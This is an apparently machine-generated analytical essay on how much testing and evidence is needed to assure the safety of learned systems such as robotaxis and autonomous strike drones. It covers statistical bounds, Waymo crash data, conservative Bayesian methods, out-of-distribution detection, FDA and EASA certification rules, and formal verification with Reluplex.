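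Road vehicles come closer to meeting these conditions than any weapon does. Waymo gathers evidence on the streets where its cars operate, passengers choose the trips, nobody makes a military-scale effort to deceive the cars, and US regulators require operators to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. US death rates since 2013 have mostly been between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.4 the fleet would still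 need to drive 214 million miles.

Those figures assume nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take around 5 billion miles. A fleet that really was that much safer would have had about 43 deaths by then, and would still pass the test only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5-billion-mile calculation, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters a great deal for a fleet with two or three deaths, but much less for one with 43. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the approximation.

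Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars go. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes. The intervals are calculated using the standard exact method for counts of rare events, with the human benchmark treated as known exactly.

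| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These are strong results. Waymo chose the method and the benchmark, but it publishes the underlying data. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, also estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

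Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Jang found no passenger on board in 52 percent of driverless crashes, and estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. That estimate concerns injuries per crash, so it doesn't cancel the reduction in the number of crashes. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes, so empty seats can't account for most of the gain.

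At the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a perfect record would barely rule out that the cars are as deadly as people. A single death would raise the distance needed to rule that out from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. After hundreds of millions of miles, the most-driven robotaxi fleet in the United States is just reaching the point where the rule of three starts to be useful for deaths.

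### Giving credit for what is known beforehand

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. A co-author of Zhao's, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim. Bayesian statistics does this by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate and updating those probabilities with the test results. But few engineers can honestly state a whole curve of probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the curve they choose can determine the answer.

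Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. In their version of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure this car meets its design target", and a lower limit on any real vehicle's failure rate. The method then uses the probability curve that gives the most pessimistic result while still fitting those statements.

In their main example the design target is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to support is merely that the car is no worse than they are. As long as nobody has died, the most pessimistic curve has only two points. It puts 90 percent of the probability exactly on the target and the other 10 percent just above the human rate. The odds in favour of a good car therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds slightly, because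 a good car is slightly more likely to complete it. If θ is the initial belief, *p* the claimed limit and *t* the target, the miles needed are about

ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − *t*).

For a 90 percent belief, the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require. It can also be applied to the drone, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a target of 1 in 100,000.

| Belief beforehand that the target is met | Car: miles without a death | Drone: clean launches |
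|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5,200 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 750 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The 50 percent row gives nearly the same result as the rule of three. The bottom row shows a danger, since an assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no test at all. The method protects against careless assumptions about the shape of the curve, but not against overconfidence in the one number people supply.

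The method also requires much more testing after a failure. Under the most pessimistic curve, the "good" car is so nearly perfect that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the distance needed to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat starting curve requires. For the drone, with a floor of one in a million, one false engagement would raise the number of launches needed from 750 to about 7,700, compared with 4,700 under the classical rule. Testing can also never support a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor has stated no belief about anything beyond it.

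Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, estimate how likely the next batch of uses is to be free of failures, which is closer to what a commander would ask. To be 99 percent sure of 46 uses without a failure, an assessor starting from a flat prior needs 4,602 clean trials. Under the conservative method, with beliefs consistent with that same prior, the number is 46,861. Under some starting beliefs, no number of clean trials can support the claim after a single failure. They also cite related work in which small departures from independence change such results significantly.

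The source of the initial 90 percent therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues expect much of it to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car, and from how often similar systems turned out to be sound. They acknowledge that engineers lack a way to prove a learned component correct. An assessor has little reason to start at 90 percent for a small strike drone whose only safeguard is its own recogniser. If the assessor's honest starting belief is 10 percent, the drone needs more testing than the classical rule requires.

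### Making rare events less rare

Simulation can also reduce the testing needed, by staging dangerous moments far more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for the difference. If a simulator makes a reckless lane change 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, each crash that follows from one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate stays unbiased, and testers need far fewer simulated miles to reach it.

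*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. The paper first checked that its simulated human traffic crashed about as often as real traffic in Michigan, 2.93 times per million miles against 3.00. Autoware crashed about 3,000 times per million miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. This result is not evidence about commercial robotaxis, but it shows that a test can expose a bad system quickly.

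The correction works only if the testers know how common each danger is. Liu's team had recorded traffic and five years of crash reports to calibrate against. A military simulator would need equivalent data on an enemy's decoys, jamming and use of civilian vehicles as cover. Without that data, it could still show how a drone fails, and the team could try to fix those failures. But estimating a failure rate per launch requires knowing how often the drone will face each tactic, which depends on the enemy's choices.

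### A few hundred shots

A typical weapon test has a few hundred shots at most. If 300 shots produce no false engagements, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-engagement rate is about 1 in 100. A drone with a real rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce that clean record about three times out of four. An army that fired 10,000 such drones a month could expect 10 false engagements a month at that rate and nearly 100 if the rate were just under the bound, and a clean 300-shot test would not rule out either rate. Ukraine's September 2026 trial allowed each maker at most three attempts. Three flights without a false engagement give an upper bound of 63 percent.

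The same small test can settle the performance question. Suppose testers launch 20 guided drones and 20 manual ones under identical conditions, and the guided drones score 15 hits to the manual drones' 3. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so after 40 launches the army knows that guidance works. If none of the 20 guided drones hit the wrong thing, the army knows only that the false engagement rate is probably below 14 percent. Benefits that appear on most launches show up within days of testing, but detecting harms that occur once in a thousand launches takes a programme about a hundred times larger, so the people who want the weapon will have their evidence before anyone has measured those harms.

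Military buyers have some reason to proceed anyway. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators of similar equipment, because sophisticated technology protects their people from the enemy, even though safety from the equipment's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. They later added that when the evidence is insufficient, an organisation can field the system with limited confidence, decline to field it, or set a looser requirement, at least for the early period of use. They would rather it chose the looser requirement openly, as a social and political judgement about acceptable risk, than claimed more than a few hundred failure-free trials can support.

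## Whether test results still hold after conditions or models change

If a drone completes 3,000 test launches without a failure, that result applies to one version of the drone in the conditions tested. Both can change within weeks. The leaves fall, the fighting moves from farmland into towns, or the enemy starts hanging nets over its lorries, and the test conditions no longer match those in which the drone flies. Developers may also retrain the recogniser on last month's footage. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so although the drone keeps its name and airframe, strictly speaking it contains a new component with no test record.

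Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, treat both a new environment and a new software version as changes in the context that produced the evidence. They say that engineers usually either reuse all of the old evidence or discard all of it. Reusing it all can make them overconfident, and discarding it means repeating the same tests.

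### When the mix of scenes changes

Suppose testers show a recogniser 2,000 vehicles. Of these, 1,800 stand in the open and 200 are partly hidden under trees or nets. The recogniser gets 9 of the open ones wrong (0.5 percent) and 11 of the hidden ones (5.5 percent), so its overall error rate is 20 in 2,000, or 1 percent. That overall rate is a weighted sum, in which the error rate for each kind of scene counts in proportion to how often the scene occurs:

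overall error = (share in the open × error in the open) + (share hidden × error when hidden)

| Situation | Open scenes | Hidden scenes | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 0.9 × 0.5% | 0.1 × 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Enemy hides most vehicles | 0.4 × 0.5% | 0.6 × 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Enemy also adopts a new kind of net | 0.4 × 0.5% | 0.6 × 20% | 12.2% |

The software is identical in all three rows. An army can work out the second row without further testing if its testers kept separate counts for each kind of scene. It can't work out the third, because the 20 percent comes from a net that nobody had photographed.

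Even the second row is uncertain. Eleven errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 10 percent, which puts the overall error between 2 and 6 percent. Testers who expected the enemy to hide its vehicles would have done better to use 1,000 images of each kind. The reported error rate would have been 3 percent instead of 1, which looks worse, but the forecast would have been much better.

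Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found the same pattern in a real detector they had trained on American street scenes. It found 65 percent of the 24,650 people in the test images. The rate was the same in clear daylight but fell to 58 percent on rainy nights, and in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found 5 of 22 people. With so few people, the true rate in fog could be anything from about 8 to 45 percent, but the overall 65 percent, though it looks very precise, clearly does not predict how well the detector works in fog.

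### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can list every net in advance, so engineers have tried to make software notice when an input differs from its training data. SafeML is a set of statistical measures for doing this. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied it to a traffic sign recogniser for vehicles that follow one another in a convoy. It works in five steps:

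1. The developers keep the training images, sorted by type of sign.
2. In use, the recogniser labels a new image, for example as a 60 km/h sign.
3. SafeML compares the pixel values in the new image with those in the training images for that label, separately for red, green and blue. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work it would take to reshape one histogram into the other.
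4. It then draws many random samples and counts how often one of them lies at least as far from the training data. That share is the p-value.
5. If the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or lower, SafeML marks the recogniser's answer as unreliable, and the vehicle can drop into a more cautious driving mode.

SafeML flagged eight of the ten cases the researchers list, including two signs that the recogniser had read correctly. The researchers acknowledge that it also sometimes misses errors. One sign that it rightly flagged was dark and partly covered. Without SafeML, the simulated vehicle kept rating its situation as safe after misreading a sign.

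A false alarm only makes a convoy drive more carefully, but it would force a strike drone beyond radio contact to break off its attack. At a threshold of 0.01, about one familiar image in 100 will trigger an alarm for each colour by chance, so a camera taking ten frames a second would produce several false alarms a minute. The workflow in *Keep your Distance* (2022) instead compares a buffer of recent inputs with the trusted data, and calls in an operator when the distance is too large. A buffer gives a steadier comparison but takes time to fill. If that takes five seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres per second will have covered 125 metres, a quarter of a 500-metre final run.

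Better thresholds would not remove SafeML's main limitation, which is that it detects differences in data, not errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier that was right 93.7 percent of the time on ordinary test pictures. Doubling the pictures' brightness lowered its accuracy to 80.4 percent, and tripling it lowered accuracy to 55.2 percent. It is unclear at what brightness a picture becomes unfamiliar.

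Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be mediocre at detecting a classifier's errors. Suppose it flagged every picture brightened by a factor of two and no ordinary ones. Given 100 of each, it would raise 100 alarms, but the classifier would have been right on about 80 of those pictures. The detector would also miss the classifier's 6 mistakes on the ordinary pictures.

Many out-of-distribution detectors examine the network's internal representation of an image instead of the image itself. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), some of their errors cannot be eliminated, because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. A network that has learned to tell tanks from lorries may have no feature that separates a lorry from an ambulance, so the detector would treat the ambulance as a familiar lorry.

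An enemy can make unfamiliar inputs even harder to detect, because the more closely a decoy tank resembles the tanks in the training pictures, the less likely a detector is to flag it. Detection should therefore work better against accidental changes, such as snow or a dirty lens, than against deliberate ones. It may also be more useful for monitoring a whole fleet than for judging a single attack. Guérin's team notes that the rate of unfamiliar inputs over time could reveal falling performance. If a brigade's drones flagged 2 percent of their images in May and 15 percent in June, its commanders would have good reason to doubt the May test results, even if they couldn't trust any individual flag.

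### Assuming that the new version is no worse

An assessor who wants to reuse old evidence after conditions or software change has to say how the new situation relates to the old one. The simplest claim is that the new one is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out the value of that claim. In their example, the self-driving car that needed 69 million miles without a death has just completed them when the company updates its software.

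If the assessor is certain that the update made nothing worse, the new version needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. The difference arises because the original calculation relied on a strong belief that the old version met its design target, while the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

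The same formula applies to a drone that must stay below one false engagement in 1,000 launches and whose old version completed 750 launches without one. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that retraining did no harm needs about 200 more clean launches. One who is 95 percent sure needs about 800, roughly as many as in the original test. Few engineers could honestly claim to be 95 percent sure after retraining a network, since fixing one mistake can bring back another.

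A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. With 10,000 clean launches of the old version, the 95 percent assessor needs about 200 more, but with 100,000 the number rises again, to about 1,000. By then, the most pessimistic explanation that still fits the evidence is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad, and a longer clean record for the old version makes that explanation more plausible.

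Aghazadeh-Chakherlou's team applied a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer with its software unchanged. They assumed 80 percent confidence that the car met its target in each season. They also assumed 90 percent confidence that it did no worse in summer than in winter, because dangerous scenes made up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. In that example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios gave as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios added less and less.

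An exchange rate of eight to one is much better than starting again, but it depends on moving to easier conditions. An army more often moves to harder ones, or meets an enemy who has been studying its drones. The assessor then has little reason to believe that things are no worse, and if that belief is weak enough, the old evidence is worthless under Zhao's method.

Insurers handle a related problem by giving old evidence a partial weight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each new release of a driverless car's software as a sudden change in risk. Waymo's record covers 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, but there is little data for each combination of city, software version and quarter. Jang therefore bases 12 to 46 percent of a city's risk estimate on its own crash record and the rest on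 the other cities. This works because the cities' crash records show how much risk varies between them, whereas armies have no comparable set of battlefields.

### Running the new model silently

Developers can also test a new model under real conditions in shadow mode, in which the old model stays in control while the new one receives the same camera images and the system records its answers. This produces evidence about the new model in current conditions without its mistakes harming anyone.

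Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS partly for evidence of this kind. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with high wind, and counts successes and failures separately in each. If the system is only 80 percent sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the situations in a weighted sum like the one above and tracks the uncertainty of each part. For the pedestrian detector, the combined estimate was the same 65 percent as with simple pooling, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large, because pooling didn't reflect how little was known about the detector's performance in fog. An engineer could respond by collecting more fog data or by keeping the detector out of fog.

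The number of situations doubles with each two-valued condition, though, so ten such conditions make 1,024 situations, most of which will have almost no data. CUBICS also never discounts old evidence, so a model whose performance has drifted can keep a good score from a year ago. And it can't account for conditions that nobody thought to define, such as a new enemy tactic.

Running a new model silently alongside the old one works better for some military systems than others. A new recogniser for surveillance footage can process the same video as the old one, and analysts can check the frames on which the two disagree, though they will miss any mistake that both models make. On a strike drone, the old model steers. If it locks on to a lorry when the new model would have chosen the car beside it, the camera never records the approach to the car that the new model would have had to handle. In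 either case, somebody has to establish what the object really was, and a brigade under fire may not have anyone to do it.

### Letting safe operation earn wider use

Developers eventually have to put a retrained model into service. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that in traditional safety engineering the first unit in service is expected to be safe enough, which may be impossible to show for a learned component. They propose fielding a system when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided that the developer can rely on feedback from use to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

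An army could do this in stages, limiting each stage to the number of launches that would cause one false engagement on average if the true rate equaled the upper confidence bound. After 300 clean test shots the bound is 1 in 100, so the first stage is 100 launches. If all of those are clean, the bound falls to 3 in 400, and the next stage allows 133. Each clean stage adds a third to the total, so eight of them raise it from 300 to about 3,000. The early stages could take place where there are few civilians, although the results would then be weak evidence of how the system performs in towns.

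Staged deployment also needs a rule for returning to an earlier stage. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their simulated test of a detector for roadworks cones, one indicator is the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each frame. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when it doesn't. This deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a long good record can outweigh a few recent violations. The quick drop makes sense when conditions are changing, because the latest failures may be the first sign of a new enemy tactic.

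How far confidence should fall after a failure depends on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can either raise a needless alarm or miss a real danger. Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind. These logs lead to the same conclusions as detailed ones until the first failure, after which the conclusions differ greatly. If the monitor had a very long clean record, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred may need about 1,000 times as many further clean decisions to regain the same confidence as one who knows only that a failure occurred.

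In one version of the calculation, no amount of further failure-free operation can restore confidence in the monitor after one particular kind of mistake. The assessor can't rule out that a sound monitor would almost never make that mistake, so a single instance is close to proof that the monitor is unsound. A coarse log hides this and makes the evidence look better than it is, even when the assessor uses a deliberately pessimistic method. An army that records "one failure in 5,000 launches" has the same problem, because the log doesn't show whether the drone missed a lorry, which a good drone does fairly often, or attacked an ambulance, which it should almost never do. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment.

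### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators already have a working rule for software that keeps changing. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance how it intends to modify a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

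- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new marketing submission.

A plan should list only a limited number of specific modifications and the performance each must achieve (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). If a manufacturer departs from the protocol or makes a change outside the plan, it needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that finds fractures in X-rays of adults might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92 percent of fractures in a test set the developers have never seen. Using the program on children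 would fall outside the plan and require a new submission.

A defence ministry could copy much of this. It could allow retraining on new footage of the same types of target, provided each version passed a fixed set of tests. A new type of target, a new theatre or less human control would require a new review. Each version would still need its own evidence, but the ministry would have decided what evidence was enough before time was short.

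Military test sets can go out of date quickly because an enemy can change how its equipment looks to fool the software. Tank pictures from last spring may be useless by autumn, whereas a good set of X-rays of broken bones stays useful for years. A military test plan would therefore have to specify how testers refresh the set, for instance by taking half of the scenes from the past month. Replaying older footage is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows whether retraining has brought back a mistake that an earlier version had stopped making. However, it doesn't show how the new version would handle a tactic that the footage doesn't contain.

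The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI medical devices before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). These devices give varying answers, and their underlying model may belong to another company that updates it. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the options in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper also include running a device in shadow mode, where its output does not affect care. The discussion paper imposes no new requirements.

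### How often to retrain

Militaries are under pressure to update their models often. Ukrainian developers retrain on fresh combat footage, and the Pentagon wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. More frequent updates leave less time to gather evidence about each version. If an army launches 10,000 drones a month, observes every result and sees no false engagements, monthly retraining lets it show that each version's false engagement rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With weekly retraining, each version gets about 2,300 launches, and the bound rises to about 1.3 in 1,000. With daily retraining, each version gets about 330 launches, and the bound is close to 1 in 100. In each case, the army has the figure only when it replaces that version.

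An army is probably right to retrain a component rarely if conditions are stable. Software that sorts satellite images of airfields, for example, may not need a new version for a year. Against an adaptive enemy, however, test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The recogniser in the first example went from 1 percent errors to 12.2 percent with no change to its software, while its test report still listed 1 percent. Its developers could have retrained it on pictures of the new net, which would have produced a better recogniser with almost no track record. The army would then have to choose between a model with good evidence about conditions that no longer exist and one with little evidence about current conditions.

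Choosing between the old and new versions is fairly easy on hits and misses, because a few dozen launches will show whether the new version finds vehicles under the new net. But there isn't adequate evidence on false engagements for either version, and no retraining schedule will provide it. An army can reduce the problem by keeping the parts that limit harm out of the network it retrains. For example, if separate rule-based software stops the drone from attacking anything outside a mapped area, updating the recogniser doesn't change that software, so the evidence that it works remains valid.

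## Evidence from design rules and mathematical proof

Regulators accept airliner software that nobody has tested for the billions of hours needed to show it meets its failure limits, because they also consider how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code. They can rely much less on such evidence for a learned component, so aviation regulators are working out what else to require. Mathematical proof can provide further evidence by showing that a property holds for every possible input to a small network, but only if someone can state that property exactly.

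### How ordinary flight software wins approval

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which both American and European regulators accept. It requires developers to trace every piece of a program to a requirement that justifies it. For example, if a drone must recover from a gust within half a second, engineers break that requirement into more detailed ones, such as how often the software must read the gyroscope, and write code for each. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, and the developer has to resolve the gap.

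The measurement is more detailed for the most critical software. Suppose a line of code opens a parachute if the engine has stopped and the drone is above 50 metres. Two tests can show the parachute both opening and staying shut. At the strictest level, developers must also show that each condition matters by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with the engine stopped but the drone too low, and one with the drone high enough but the engine running.

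The number of required checks depends on how bad a failure could be. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) gives the counts for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. The table lists them beside the failure limits that aviation regulators set for each kind of harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
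| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |

Level A has one more objective than Level B, yet the permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower. Rushby finds this puzzling, because testing the parachute line three times instead of twice can't measure such a drop. His explanation, which builds on an idea of Littlewood's, is that the checks support a claim of a different sort, namely that the program may contain no faults at all. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults will never fail. If an assessor is 99.9 percent sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 in 1,000, whether it flies for an hour or a century. In general,

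P(fails) = P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect),

and since the first factor can't exceed 1, the chance of failure is never greater than the chance of imperfection. Each extra check gives the assessor more reason to think that no fault remains.

This argument doesn't work for a learned recogniser. If its developer reports that it finds 96 percent of vehicles, it is known to be imperfect, so P(imperfect) is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the failure rate. The assessor needs to know how often the recogniser fails, but Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the existing software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

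### Where a learned component breaks the trace

The trace breaks at "recognise a tank", because nobody can write the detailed requirements that would come next, and no engineer can connect an individual number in the network to a purpose. Test coverage also loses its meaning. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. That test could use a photograph of an empty field instead of a tank.

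Some of the old evidence still applies. Engineers can trace and test the code that does the multiplications and check the chip it runs on. Developers train networks on large computers and then convert them to run on small onboard ones, perhaps rounding the numbers to save memory. This conversion can change some answers, so engineers have to check it too.

Rushby observes that failures in safety-critical systems seem to come mostly from software that correctly implements wrong requirements. Learned components make such errors harder to find, because nobody can check ten thousand training videos the way a reviewer checks a specification.

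### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance": planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and can handle inputs that weren't in its training data. A 2024 EASA concept paper describes the steps.

The developer first defines the operating conditions as ranges of measurable quantities, including sensor properties such as image brightness and blur from vibration. The data must then meet written requirements covering where each picture came from, how accurately the labellers marked it, and whether the whole collection represents the defined conditions. Developers keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final test, although EASA may tolerate some overlap for less critical uses.

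An auditor must be able to use the training records to trace any version of the model back to its raw data. The developer must also quantify how much worse the model might perform on new inputs than on its training data, and show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says that models must learn offline, not in service, and that updates must go through a controlled and documented change process. Under a similar rule, a drone maker could still retrain on last month's footage, but would have to document the new data and repeat the checks that the change affects. A firm that retrains weekly would struggle to do this by hand.

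EASA's AI rules are still unfinished. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it had published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write them into the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present and to reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

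In parallel, industry and regulators are writing a joint standard, which the American engineering body SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee dates from 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard missed that date, and in late October the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

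The first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, and only up to Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee couldn't agree on guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA won't initially accept learned components at those levels either. The levels were not made for weapons, but A and B are reserved for failures that can kill. If a military regulator borrowed the two frameworks, neither would cover a recogniser that might send a drone into an ambulance.

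The FAA has gone case by case instead. Its first worked example is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact network to replace a slower algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, and the two sides agreed on what evidence would be enough. The FAA worries that the joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. That worry seems right for learned components, because even a good process leaves some errors, and someone has to measure them. But the measurement is only as good as the test data, which the process rules protect.

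### From a system target to a requirement for the model

A developer can't determine how accurate a model has to be from good data or careful records. Pai shows how to determine this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system uses a neural network to look for the sign in images from a forward camera.

Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out of the window, so its probability may not exceed 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Based on an analysis of all the possible causes, missed signs may cause it on no more than 4 in 10,000 flights. Aircraft meet two signs per flight on average, so the system may miss no more than 2 in 10,000 signs.

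The network doesn't have to be that good on each picture. It sees 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The warning fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of that is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ from *i* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*),

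where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images it misses. At *p* = 0.124 the result is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai leaves a margin and sets the requirement at 0.1, where the result is about 5 in 100,000. A network that overlooks one image in ten is therefore accurate enough for a system that may overlook only one sign in 5,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the network's misses are independent, because 12 pictures of the same sign taken seconds apart resemble one another. Suppose the network misses 9 percent of the images of clean signs, but one sign in 100 is covered in snow and the network misses it in every image. Its overall miss rate of 9.9 percent meets the requirement, but the pilots get no warning for at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

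Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent. He says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the system with realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable, but it brings back much of the testing that the calculation seemed to avoid. He estimates that testers need 26,393 independent images to measure the network's error rate precisely enough. At 12 images per approach, they could collect that many in 2,200 approaches, but the correlated images might provide little more information than 2,200 independent ones. By the rule of three, showing directly that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 would take 15,000 approaches without a miss.

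The same reasoning can still make a weapon test smaller. Suppose an army allows one false engagement per 1,000 launches, a civilian vehicle is near the target on one launch in 20, and the recogniser makes false engagements only on those launches. The recogniser may then choose the civilian vehicle on at most one in 50 of them. Testers who place a civilian vehicle near the target every time need about 150 launches without a false engagement, instead of 3,000. The smaller test depends on the one-in-20 figure, though. If the fighting moves into a town and civilian vehicles are near the target on half of launches, a recogniser that barely met the requirement would make ten false engagements per 1,000 launches.

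### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof does not rely on sampling. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then examined those networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

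Each network has 300 internal units in six layers of 50. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: no action, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Because the inputs are physical quantities, the researchers could state exactly how a network should behave. For example, it should advise a strong right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Katz's team proved that the network they checked does this for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

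Another property requires the network to either repeat its previous advice or report that the conflict is over if the two aircraft are far apart in height and that advice was a weak left turn. The software found an input for which one network did neither. Random testing might have taken a very long time to find this input, and once the engineers had it, they could reproduce the error at will.

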